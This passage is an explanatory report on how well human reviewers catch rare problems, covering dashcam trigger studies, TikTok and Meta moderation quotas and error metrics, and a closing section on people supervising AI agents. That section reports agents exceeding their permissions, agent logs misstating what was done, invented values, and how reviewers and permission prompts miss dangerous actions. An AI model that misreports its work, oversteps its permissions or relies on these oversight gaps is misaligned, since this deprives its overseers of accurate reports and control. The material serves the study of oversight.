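Raising the threshold from 0.3 g to 0.5 g gives reviewers 1,645 fewer clips to watch but misses 25 more dangerous events. Reviewers can also miss events in the clips they watch. If they recognise 90% of the dangerous events they are shown, the programme catches 63 of the 100 at 0.5 g (0.70 × 0.90). Reviewing the clips more carefully cannot recover the 30 events that the sensor did not flag.

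A company can have people judge the clips it already has to estimate precision but not recall, because a camera that saves only triggered clips keeps no record of the events it missed.

### A study that recorded everything

Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) kept the full recordings in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*. They fitted each of 100 cars around Washington, DC, with five cameras, radar and motion sensors, and recorded nearly all the driving in each car for about a year. The 241 drivers covered about two million miles. The published total of recorded hours is almost 43,000 in one place and about 47,400 in another.

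The researchers recorded continuously because a trigger threshold chosen in advance might have permanently lost valuable events. Once they had about a tenth of the expected data, they set the triggers very loosely, and reviewers sorted all the clips into valid and invalid events. The researchers then tightened the triggers step by step and counted how many events of each kind remained. They wanted to miss fewer than 10% of valid events and keep the false-alarm rate below 30%.

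This proved difficult, because ordinary drivers brake, accelerate and steer much less uniformly than the truck drivers in earlier studies. The researchers chose to accept many false alarms so that they would miss few events. Reviewers viewed more than 110,000 clips and found 10,548 valid events, so less than 10% of the clips were useful detections. Most of these events were minor conflicts. About one clip in 130 (830 in total) showed a crash or a near-crash, in which someone had to brake or steer sharply to avoid a crash.

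Precision would probably have been even lower if the researchers had triggered clips on acceleration alone. Braking at 0.6 g always triggered a clip, but braking between 0.4 and 0.5 g did so only if the car was within 100 feet of the vehicle ahead and on course to hit it within four seconds. Drivers could also flag an event by pressing a button.

Even with so many false alarms, the triggers saved a lot of viewing. Each clip lasted 90 seconds, so 110,000 of them come to 2,750 hours, or about 6% of the footage. Describing the valid events probably took about as long as watching the clips. The researchers expected reviewers to describe four an hour, and at that rate 10,548 events would take over 2,600 hours.

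### How the reviewers were checked

The researchers recruited 11 reviewers, mostly by advertising to graduate students. New reviewers had about four hours of training on the software and procedures, practised with an experienced colleague, and then worked alone under supervision. Everyone met weekly to discuss difficult clips and spent half an hour a week checking their own or each other's work. Managers described all the crashes and near-crashes themselves.

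Near the end of the project, the reviewers took three tests of 20 clips each. On average, they agreed with an expert's judgment 88.4% of the time, with scores on a single test ranging from 65% to 100%. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.65, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Dingus and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, given how subjective the task was.

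With so many invalid clips, a reviewer who wrongly accepted 5% of them would add about 5,000 false events to the roughly 10,000 real ones. The agreement scores don't show how many errors were wrongly accepted clips. A 20-clip test is also too short to reproduce the long runs of invalid clips that can make people miss rare targets.

### What a stricter trigger would lose

Dingus and colleagues were preparing for a study of 5,000 or more cars, too many to record continuously. They estimated that a stricter combination of triggers, adjusted to each driver's normal habits, could keep 71.9% of near-crashes while letting through 20.2% of invalid clips. The table applies these rates to the study's 761 near-crashes and roughly 100,000 invalid clips, leaving out crashes and minor conflicts.

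| | Loose triggers | Stricter triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes flagged | 761 | 547 |
| Invalid clips flagged | 100,000 | 20,200 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Viewing time at 90 seconds a clip | 2,520 hours | 520 hours |

The stricter triggers would cut viewing time by about 2,000 hours but miss 214 near-crashes. Finding each of those would take more than nine hours of viewing on average, compared with about one hour for each near-crash that the stricter triggers catch.

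Of the study's 82 crashes, 49 were weak ones, such as running over a kerb or a small animal. A stricter trigger that relies on a strong jolt might miss some of these, although the researchers expected it to lose few crashes because an impact usually produces a sharp spike in acceleration.

The 71.9% is also not true recall, because the researchers counted misses only among the events their loosest triggers had flagged. Finding the events those triggers missed would require people to watch untriggered footage. If the triggers missed one in ten crashes and near-crashes, there would be about 92 missed events in 43,000 hours. A reviewer would have to watch about 470 hours of footage for each one and notice it when it appeared.

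### A trial at two trucking companies

FMCSA's trial tested whether a programme of triggered clips and coaching reduces risky driving. It used DriveCam cameras in 50 trucks at each of two companies. Carrier A ran long-haul routes from the south-eastern United States, and Carrier B made local and short-haul deliveries in the north-west. For the first four weeks, the cameras saved clips, but managers could see them only if there had been a crash. For the next 13 weeks, managers could see the clips and coach drivers, and a light on the camera flashed whenever it saved a clip. The results cover 36 drivers at Carrier A and 41 at Carrier B, and exclude those who left, had faulty cameras or took part too briefly.

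The average rate of risky events fell by 38% at Carrier A, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and by 52% at Carrier B, from 4.0 to 1.9. The published p-values are 0.046 and 0.03, but they match one-tailed tests, which can detect only a fall. Under a two-tailed test, both would be above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Severe events fell by 59% and 44%, but there were too few for either fall to be statistically significant. The whole trial had only seven collisions, too few to show whether the programme prevented crashes.

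Dividing the published counts by the miles driven shows which behaviour changed. An event can count towards more than one row.

| Events per 10,000 miles | A, before | A, during | B, before | B, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.99 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| Driver unbelted | 0.72 | 0.29 | 3.02 | 0.50 |
| Following too closely | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Events with an unbelted driver account for more than half of the fall at Carrier A. At Carrier B, other events became more common, so the total fell by less than the number of events with an unbelted driver. Drivers at both companies followed too closely about as often as before or more often.

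Some drivers at Carrier B may have started wearing seat belts, since managers sent messages reminding them to. But drivers also began covering the camera that faced them. Analysts logged two events with a blocked camera in the first four weeks and 276 in the next 13, and in these they could not see whether the driver was wearing a belt. The company's official count for those 13 weeks was only 117 events, so it must have left out at least 159 of the blocked ones. If about 130 of those hid an unbelted driver, the rate did not fall at all. Hickman and Hanowski accept that the sabotage casts some doubt on Carrier B's results. At Carrier A, faulty cameras lost some of the early events, so the real improvement may have been larger than reported.

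### Recording, review or coaching?

Drivers knew about the cameras and DriveCam's analysts reviewed clips in both periods, so comparing the periods does not measure the effect of recording or of the analysts' review. Drivers may have been more careful at first and relaxed later, in which case the trial understates the programme's benefit. The light, the managers' access to clips and the coaching all began together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. There was also no comparison group, so a change in weather or routes could have affected the results.

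To isolate the effect of coaching, Hickman and Hanowski split Carrier A's drivers into 13 who had watched a clip with their manager and 23 who had not. The coached drivers' rate fell by a statistically significant amount, from 1.65 to 0.95 events per 10,000 miles. The others' rate fell from 2.11 to 1.39, which was not statistically significant. They took this as evidence that coaching with video strengthens the programme, but the two falls are almost the same size (0.70 and 0.72).

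The groups also differed from the start. Managers tended to coach drivers who had been in serious events, and the coached group began with about ten times as many severe events per mile as the others. Drivers who have had an unusually bad month tend to have a more normal one afterwards, whether or not they are coached.

Carrier B barely followed the coaching plan. Its drivers reported that the manager had shown the clip in only one of 14 questionnaires completed after coaching, compared with eight of ten at Carrier A. Yet Carrier B reported the larger fall. General reminders and knowing that managers were now watching may have been enough to change how people drove, or the covered cameras may have created the apparent improvement.

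Other researchers emphasise coaching more. In Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, Andrew Miller of Virginia Tech said that monitoring systems "weren't necessarily effective on their own" but that behaviour changed once there was some accountability. He considered this consistent with earlier findings from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

FMCSA's report also describes a study by McGehee and colleagues, who gave newly licensed teenagers event-triggered cameras and had parents review the clips with them each week. Risky events fell from 8.6 to 2.1 per 1,000 miles over 18 weeks. New drivers also improve with practice, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop.

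A clearer test would randomly assign drivers to recording alone, recording with the flashing light, or recording with coaching. Hickman and Hanowski recommended a simpler improvement, adding a separate group of drivers who would get no feedback at any point in the study.

### Events that cause no jolt

A driver who closes her eyes for three seconds on an empty, straight road does not brake or swerve, so an acceleration sensor registers nothing unusual. The cars in the 100-car study were much better equipped and had side radar, but none of the triggers used it. If a car drifted towards the one beside it, there might be no clip unless someone reacted sharply or the driver pressed the button.

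Acceleration triggers are better at catching behaviour that lasts a long time. A driver who never wears a seat belt will be unbelted in any clip that a hard brake triggers, which helps explain why analysts at Carrier B found so many unbelted drivers. A fleet could also save some clips at random, but it would need a great many to find rare events.

Vision models can flag a phone or closed eyes even when the vehicle doesn't jolt, but they detect only the behaviours they were trained to recognise. Someone also has to decide how confident the model must be before it raises an alert, which again means trading recall against precision. DriveCam used an acceleration trigger in the 2010 trial, so those results don't measure the accuracy of vision alerts.

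### False alerts and vendor evidence

False alerts could make drivers and managers stop taking the system seriously. Carrier A's drivers covered about 2,000 miles a week and, at the initial rate, had a valid event about once every two and a half weeks. If only one flag in ten were valid, roughly as in the 100-car study, each driver would trigger about four flags a week. Analysts can filter out false alerts before a manager sees them, but the driver will already have seen the light flash.

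Drivers might not accept the cameras even if the alerts were accurate. At Carrier B, the researchers observed little trust between drivers and managers even when the programme was being introduced. Drivers at the two companies most often complained about privacy and the size of the device. The camera could record drivers resting in the sleeper berth, although they were allowed to cover it there.

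Another objection is that the vendor was closely involved in producing the evidence. DriveCam provided the cameras for free, found both trucking companies, chose the threshold and classified the clips. It was the only company to answer the researchers' public call for a system to test. In the trial's favour, a public agency funded it, university researchers analysed the results, and the threshold stayed the same throughout. But the main outcome depended on DriveCam's employees deciding which clips counted as risky. Outside reviewers could have checked those decisions by classifying a random sample of clips without knowing whether each came from before or after coaching began.

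## Content moderation under quotas

Trucking companies can have people judge every clip their cameras flag, because each driver produces only a few a week. Social media companies have far more video to check, so their content moderators, who decide whether posts break the platform's rules, work to daily quotas.

### How a video reaches a moderator

Much of the public detail concerns the short-video app TikTok. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in 2024 and failed to redact parts of the complaint properly, so reporters were able to read them before a judge sealed the complaint. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) uses those parts to describe the review process. Software usually does the first round, flagging pornographic, violent or political content. People do the later rounds, but only for videos that have reached a certain number of views. Moderators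 also review videos that users report, according to a former moderator's lawsuit covered by Courthouse News.

Each route can miss something different. Software misses violations it does not recognise, much as a dashcam trigger misses events that cause no jolt. Users may not report a video if everyone who watches it likes it. A view threshold sends the most-watched videos to moderators but leaves harmful videos with few views to the software.

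The moderator can remove the video or leave it up. RTÉ's *Internal TikTok documents reveal moderation failures and concerns* describes a middle option, a "not recommended" label that keeps the video out of users' feeds but lets them find it by searching. Written rules make these decisions faster, sometimes by requiring moderators to ignore what they suspect. For example, Allyn and colleagues describe an instruction not to act on reports that a user is under 13 unless the account itself lists an age under 13.

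Moderators could not watch every video. TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 380 million uploads a day. If each moderator watched 900 videos a day, TikTok would need more than 420,000 moderators working every day to watch them all.

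### Nine hundred videos a day

The figure of 900 comes from a moderator in Bogotá whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, interviewed for *Behind TikTok’s boom* (2022). He had about 15 seconds to view each video. Meeting his targets for output, timekeeping and accuracy could add a quarter to his base salary, but he usually earned close to the base. In Jacobin's *Berlin’s Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (2025), a moderator gives a similar figure of 800 to 1,000 videos a day.

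Two American lawsuits describe a time limit instead. Candie Frazier, a moderator in Las Vegas, sued TikTok and its owner ByteDance in December 2021. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), she claimed that moderators had at most 25 seconds per video and watched three to ten videos at once. The Miami Herald adds that they had to be right 80% of the time. WYSU (2022) reported that a second suit in 2022 made much the same claims and alleged that moderators watched several videos at once to meet their quotas. These are allegations, not court findings, and TikTok declined to comment on the second suit.

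| Account | Reported pace | Average time per video |
|---|---|---|
| Bogotá, 2022 | 900 in a shift with 7 working hours | 28 seconds, including the decision |
| Berlin, 2025 | 800 to 1,000 a day | 29 to 36 seconds, if the day has 8 working hours |
| US lawsuits, 2021–22 | At most 25 seconds, with three to ten playing at once | 2.5 to 8 seconds, if attention is divided equally |

The Bogotá moderator's pace is less extraordinary when measured in hours of footage. At 15 seconds each, 900 videos come to 3.75 hours, which he watched over seven hours of work. He could make 900 decisions because the videos were short, a person or system had already selected them, and written rules defined what counted as a violation.

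His quota is therefore not evidence that anyone can review long recordings quickly. An eight-hour recording cut into 15-second pieces would make 1,920 pieces, which would take more than two days to review at his rate. The pieces would also be harder to judge than separate videos, because an action in the seventh hour may be wrong only because of something that happened in the first.

When a video runs longer than the time limit, the moderator has to skip parts of it, judge it by its opening, or play it faster and have less time to notice brief events. Watching ten videos at once probably causes misses too, as watching more screens did in some surveillance tests. None of these accounts gives how many violations moderators missed at different speeds. To find out, a company could give moderators the same videos under different time limits and compare their decisions with those of experts who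 had no limit.

### What an 80% accuracy target measures

Companies commonly check a moderator's accuracy by having an auditor judge a sample of the same videos. The moderator's score is the share of decisions on which the two agree.

Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 videos, of which 50 break the rules. She removes 25 of those and wrongly removes five others. An auditor who makes no mistakes would agree with her on 970 decisions, so she scores 97% even though she missed half of the violations. A colleague who approved all 1,000 videos without watching them would score 95%, and both would meet an 80% target.

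Violations may be rarer than this in real queues. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, according to Social Media Today. The other 6.1 million or so, divided among 3,738 moderators, come to roughly 13 removals per moderator per working day. If each moderator watched 900 videos a day, about 1.5% would end in removal. The estimate is rough because some moderators may spend their time on comments, advertisements or appeals.

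Auditors make mistakes too. If the auditor and the moderator overlook the same two-second detail, the score counts their shared error as a correct decision. As with dashcam footage, estimating what the whole system misses would require checking a random sample of all uploads, not only those that reached a moderator.

Even then, the estimate depends on the people doing the checking. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has reviewers label samples of posts to estimate how common violations are. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this apparent rise of about half to changes in reviewer training and procedures, not to users posting more nudity. This suggests that training can greatly change how many violations reviewers find, though it doesn't directly test whether two reviewers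 agree.

### What the transparency reports count

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives four of the platforms' own figures for how their software performed.

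| | Accuracy: decisions that were right | Precision: flagged items that were violations | Recall: violations that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations, yet its accuracy rounds to 100% because nearly all posts are harmless. YouTube's three figures imply that about 1.1% of items broke the rules, if they all describe the same set of items. In that case, a program that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have defined the term unusually.

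TikTok reports much better figures, but they are consistent with each other only if about 96% of the items in its test were violations. The company removes roughly 0.5% of uploads, so the test apparently used videos that had already been singled out. If so, the 93.8% does not show what share of the violations among all uploads the software finds. Snapchat's three figures (84% accuracy, 94% precision and 95% recall) cannot all describe the same set of items, because they would require more violations than items.

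Another reason to treat the reports cautiously is that they don't match the records platforms submitted to the EU's public database. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but submitted records of only 169 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

In an internal message quoted in the Kentucky complaint, TikTok staff called the company's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because "these metrics do not account for the content that we miss", according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The complaint also lists "leakage" rates, the share of violating content that TikTok failed to remove. They include 35.71% for content normalising paedophilia, 39.13% for minor physical abuse and 100% for fetishising minors.

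These rates may come from very small samples, since 35.71% is 5 out of 14 and 39.13% is 9 out of 23. But few other published figures count misses by category, and these show how a good overall figure could hide poor results for rare but serious violations. TikTok said the complaint cherry-picked quotes and took outdated documents out of context.

Missed videos can spread widely. RTÉ describes an internal TikTok study of suicide and self-harm videos that had passed two rounds of moderation. The videos averaged 75,370 views before TikTok found and removed them. TikTok replied that 99% of the content it removes has fewer than 10,000 views before removal. Both figures can be true, because the self-harm videos could be in the remaining 1%.

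### Why appeals don't reveal the misses

Platforms have also used appeals to measure errors. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 defined the error rate as the proportion of videos and ads that the company reinstated after an appeal, which was about 6%. TikTok's report for the following quarter used the proportion of decisions that the company had overturned, which was 1.4%. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from the new definition.

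The reported reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, users appeal 50 of the removals, and it reverses 20. It can report that it reversed 40% of appeals or 2% of removals. Neither figure is the true error rate, because some users whose videos were wrongly removed never appeal, and a second reviewer can also be wrong.

Official error rates can sound alarming or reassuring depending on what they are a share of. Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The same report puts the precision of removals at over 90% on Facebook and over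 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the 1,500 decisions it ruled on, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Some of those reversals happened only because the platform had not sent the content for review. Users also cared enough to pursue these disputes, so the disputed decisions are not typical of all moderation decisions.

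Appeals against removals cannot reveal videos that should have been removed but weren't. Users can sometimes challenge a decision to leave up a video they reported, but someone first has to notice the violation.

### Harm to moderators

Moderators at Telus, a contractor that reviews TikTok videos in Turkey, told TBIJ (2025) that they removed footage of child abuse, terrorism and self-harm under strict accuracy targets. Almost all of the 13 people interviewed said the work had affected them, and several reported depression, stress or trouble sleeping. Frazier's lawsuit says she developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, former moderators in Kenya, whom Meta's contractors paid $1.50 an hour, have also described PTSD in lawsuits.

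Interviews and lawsuits show that some moderators suffer serious harm, but not how many. People who have been harmed may be more likely to speak to a reporter or sue. These accounts also include no comparison with people in similar jobs who see no disturbing material, and they don't show whether distress makes moderators miss more violations.

The Berlin moderator quoted by Jacobin said people last three or four years on average before they can no longer take the work. If so, platforms regularly lose their most experienced reviewers.

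Shorter shifts would reduce moderators' exposure. According to PhillyVoice (2021), Frazier's suit claims that other platforms limit moderators to four hours, while TikTok required 12-hour shifts with an hour for lunch and two 15-minute breaks. That would leave 10.5 hours of viewing a day. The suit presents the four-hour limit as a way to protect moderators' health, so it doesn't show how long a person can watch before accuracy falls.

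### Replacing moderators with software

TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, or 41% fewer. In July 2025, staff in Berlin went on strike over plans to replace about 150 of them with AI (Desmarais, 2025, *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs*). The union said that outside contractors with much worse working conditions would take over part of the work (The Left Berlin, 2025, *TikTok refuses to take responsibility*).

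A year later, TikTok announced about 300 job cuts in Ireland and hundreds of new specialist posts in Dublin. The company said automated systems had found and deleted about 97% of the content it removed between January and April 2026 (Moise, 2026, *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*).

The automated share of removals can rise because people do less, so a high share does not show that the software works well. If software removes 94 videos and moderators remove 6, the automated share is 94%. If the platform then cuts its staff and moderators remove only 3, the share rises to 97%, even though the software has not improved and the platform has missed 3 more violations.

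Former TikTok moderators told reporters that the software mistakes fingers shaped like a gun for real firearms and stains on walls for blood, and that it struggles with coded messages written in emoji. The Berlin works council, which represents employees, made a similar complaint about context. It said, for example, that the algorithm repeatedly marked posts with rainbow flags as controversial or as hate speech, according to heise online's *Berlin*.

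Meta began introducing more advanced AI moderation in March 2026 and plans to rely less on outside contractors. People will still make critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*. Meta employees told The Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the AI removes legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) relays the Guardian's report and includes Meta's reply that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more violations.

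Even if those figures are right, the AI may still miss many violations. If human moderators caught half of the violations in Meta's test, an AI that caught 10% more would catch 55%. The comparison also depends on who decided which posts were violations, since training can change how reviewers label posts.

European law leaves the choice between people and software largely to the platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not set the number of moderators a platform needs, but requires it to enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025). The number of removals or successful appeals would not show a regulator whether a platform misses more violations after cutting its staff. To find out, the regulator would need the platform to check random samples of all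 uploads before and after the cuts, using the same rules and equally trained reviewers.

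## Direct evidence on people checking AI agents

Most camera footage shows people or vehicles, but a session recording shows a computer screen. This difference should make some parts of a reviewer's job easier and others harder. No experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of recording, so the comparison below rests on reasoning.

### How agent recordings differ from camera footage

Most of what appears on a screen is text, which should make agent recordings harder to review than camera footage. A viewer can see at a glance that a man is running across a car park, but she has to read an email to know whether anything is wrong with it. An agent may open a 500-word page and leave it three seconds later. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for that page, so she has to pause the recording or skip most of the text.

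Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for pages to load or for the model to choose the next action. Software can cut the stretches where the picture does not change, which should make review easier. But it could cut something important if the agent was working in another browser tab while the visible page stayed the same.

Dialog boxes that close quickly should make review harder. A box asking whether to replace an existing file may vanish within a second because the agent clicks it immediately. If the software stores a screenshot every few seconds instead of a video, the recording may not show the box at all.

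The greatest difficulty is probably that a reviewer can't tell from an action's appearance alone whether it is a problem. A thief has to reach for the cash box, and a reviewer can watch for that movement. But an agent emailing a salary list fills in the same form and clicks the same button whether it picks the right Maria or the wrong one. The reviewer can spot the mistake only if she knows who should have received the list. Similarly, she can't tell that an agent exceeded its permission without knowing what it was allowed to do.

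An action log that lists the agent's clicks and typing alongside the video should make review easier. The reviewer can search it for every payment or outgoing email and go straight to those moments, which replaces some open-ended watching with a search for specific actions. But if the log includes the agent's own description of its work, that description may be wrong, and it may influence what the reviewer notices, as other people's accounts can.

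She can also pause and rewind, which should help with dense text and ambiguous actions once she has noticed a reason to stop.

### Watching videos of an agent

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports the closest test of how well people review agent recordings. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recorded videos of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing the other eight. They could pause a video, let it continue to approve the agent's actions, or skip it to reject them. The researchers had not told them that the study was about manipulative designs.

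The researchers write that supervision helped people avoid manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their published percentages show an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a decline in two. Much of the improvement may also have come from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks by itself. In the other five, it stopped to ask the user what to do, so these tasks are a better test of the viewers:

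| Manipulative design | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |

On average, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when watching. Each percentage represents only about 11 people.

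Viewers could avoid a manipulation without noticing it. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. In the questionnaires, people reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of answers about watched tasks, compared with 59% of answers about tasks people did themselves. Several viewers said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the browser view, and often missed actions while switching.

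### Checking finished work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied errors that Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft Research, had made by itself. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent on live tasks. In one task, they had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read and believed the log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

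In the final study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They had about five minutes per task, and half of the answers were wrong. For some tasks, they saw only the ordinary record of screenshots and text. For others, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

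| | Ordinary record | Record with added list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The list saved time but did not help people find more errors, and those who missed errors were more confident. The researchers prepared the lists by hand, so software-generated lists might work less well. Participants also saw far more errors than a reviewer normally would if most runs succeed, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

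The middle study tested three ways of summarising the record. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though they used the designs on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

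People also miss errors in the work of coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the planted faults passed the automatic checks, and participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

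Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The extra time may have helped them catch the fault, but fixing it also takes time. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with agents.

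A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the automatic checks had failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a fault-free task came in between. These results are tentative because they come from 12 and six people, respectively. Passing checks can also give false reassurance outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

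People do better when they have a specific question to answer. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), a program for viewing records of agent runs, eight people answered questions about what agents had done and produced. They were faster with AgentGUI than with another interface and got 93% right instead of 80%. They knew from the questions what to look for, so these scores do not measure how many unexpected errors they would have noticed.

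Finding the source of a known error can still be slow. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes eight people who traced agents' mistakes by reading the history from beginning to end. Repeatedly halving the part of the history to search (bisection) would often be faster for a mistake that leaves a lasting change, such as a wrong address saved in a customer's account.

No published study seems to have asked people to watch hours of agent recordings and look for anything wrong. The Operator and Magentic-UI sessions lasted about an hour, including instructions and interviews. They cannot show how many errors a reviewer would catch in the sixth hour of a shift, or when only one recording in a hundred contains an error.

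### Approving actions one at a time

Some agents ask for permission as they work so that a person can stop a harmful action before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so this rate does not show that users miss dangerous ones. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99%. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

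Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles a vigilance decrement, although testers who had handled that many requests may have been quicker to click from the start. All the testers were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

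An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it let through, so together they would have blocked 943. Anthropic was testing its own product and did not report in its announcement how often the classifier or the testers blocked harmless commands.

Letting users write their own rules may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which kinds of action an agent could take, which it could never take and which needed their approval. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. The total leaves out requests that participants refused, so these figures don't give the approval rate for such requests.

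Many people turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about how agents handle files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed all actions automatically, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request did not make clear what the command would do.

People may also overestimate how carefully they check. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 75.9% of users said they check an AI's work, but only 24% noticed the first security warning the researchers included.

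### How consistently people label recorded runs

Researchers who test agents often have people label recorded runs. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether 931 runs by phone agents had succeeded. They could play a video of each run, step through the screenshots and read the agent's instructions and reasoning. Two to four students labelled each run independently, and pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time.

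About half of the runs had failed, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. After correcting for this chance agreement, the students' kappa is about 0.77. The students judged whether each run achieved a stated goal. A reviewer who also has to notice unwanted side effects has a harder job.

Agreement can be much lower on details. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts read transcripts of AI agents working together, and their kappa for whether the agents had made up any values was only 0.40. The researchers say this is because it is hard to find every invented value in a long transcript.

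People can also recognise a failed run without finding its cause. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one annotator with a software-engineering background looked for the step at which each of 30 failed runs had gone wrong. Ten successful runs were mixed in, and the annotator was careful not to flag those. But at most of the steps the annotator chose, the agent's chance of success had already fallen or did not change. This was only one person, so others might do better.

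The record often contains clues that a reviewer could use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An AI model made these judgments, so they do not show how often a person would spot the evidence.

Labelling is slow work. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes runs with hundreds of steps, which a judge has to assess against tens of smaller goals. Because human evaluation is expensive, many researchers use language models as judges instead. They usually test these judges by comparing them with people:

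| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *iOSWorld* (2026) | Whether phone agents completed tasks | Kappa of at least 0.64 with each of four annotators |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four kinds of failure in teams of agents | Kappa of 0.51 to 0.73 with the experts' majority vote |
| *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) | Hallucinations (false or unsupported output) in 224 runs | 92% recall and 80% precision |

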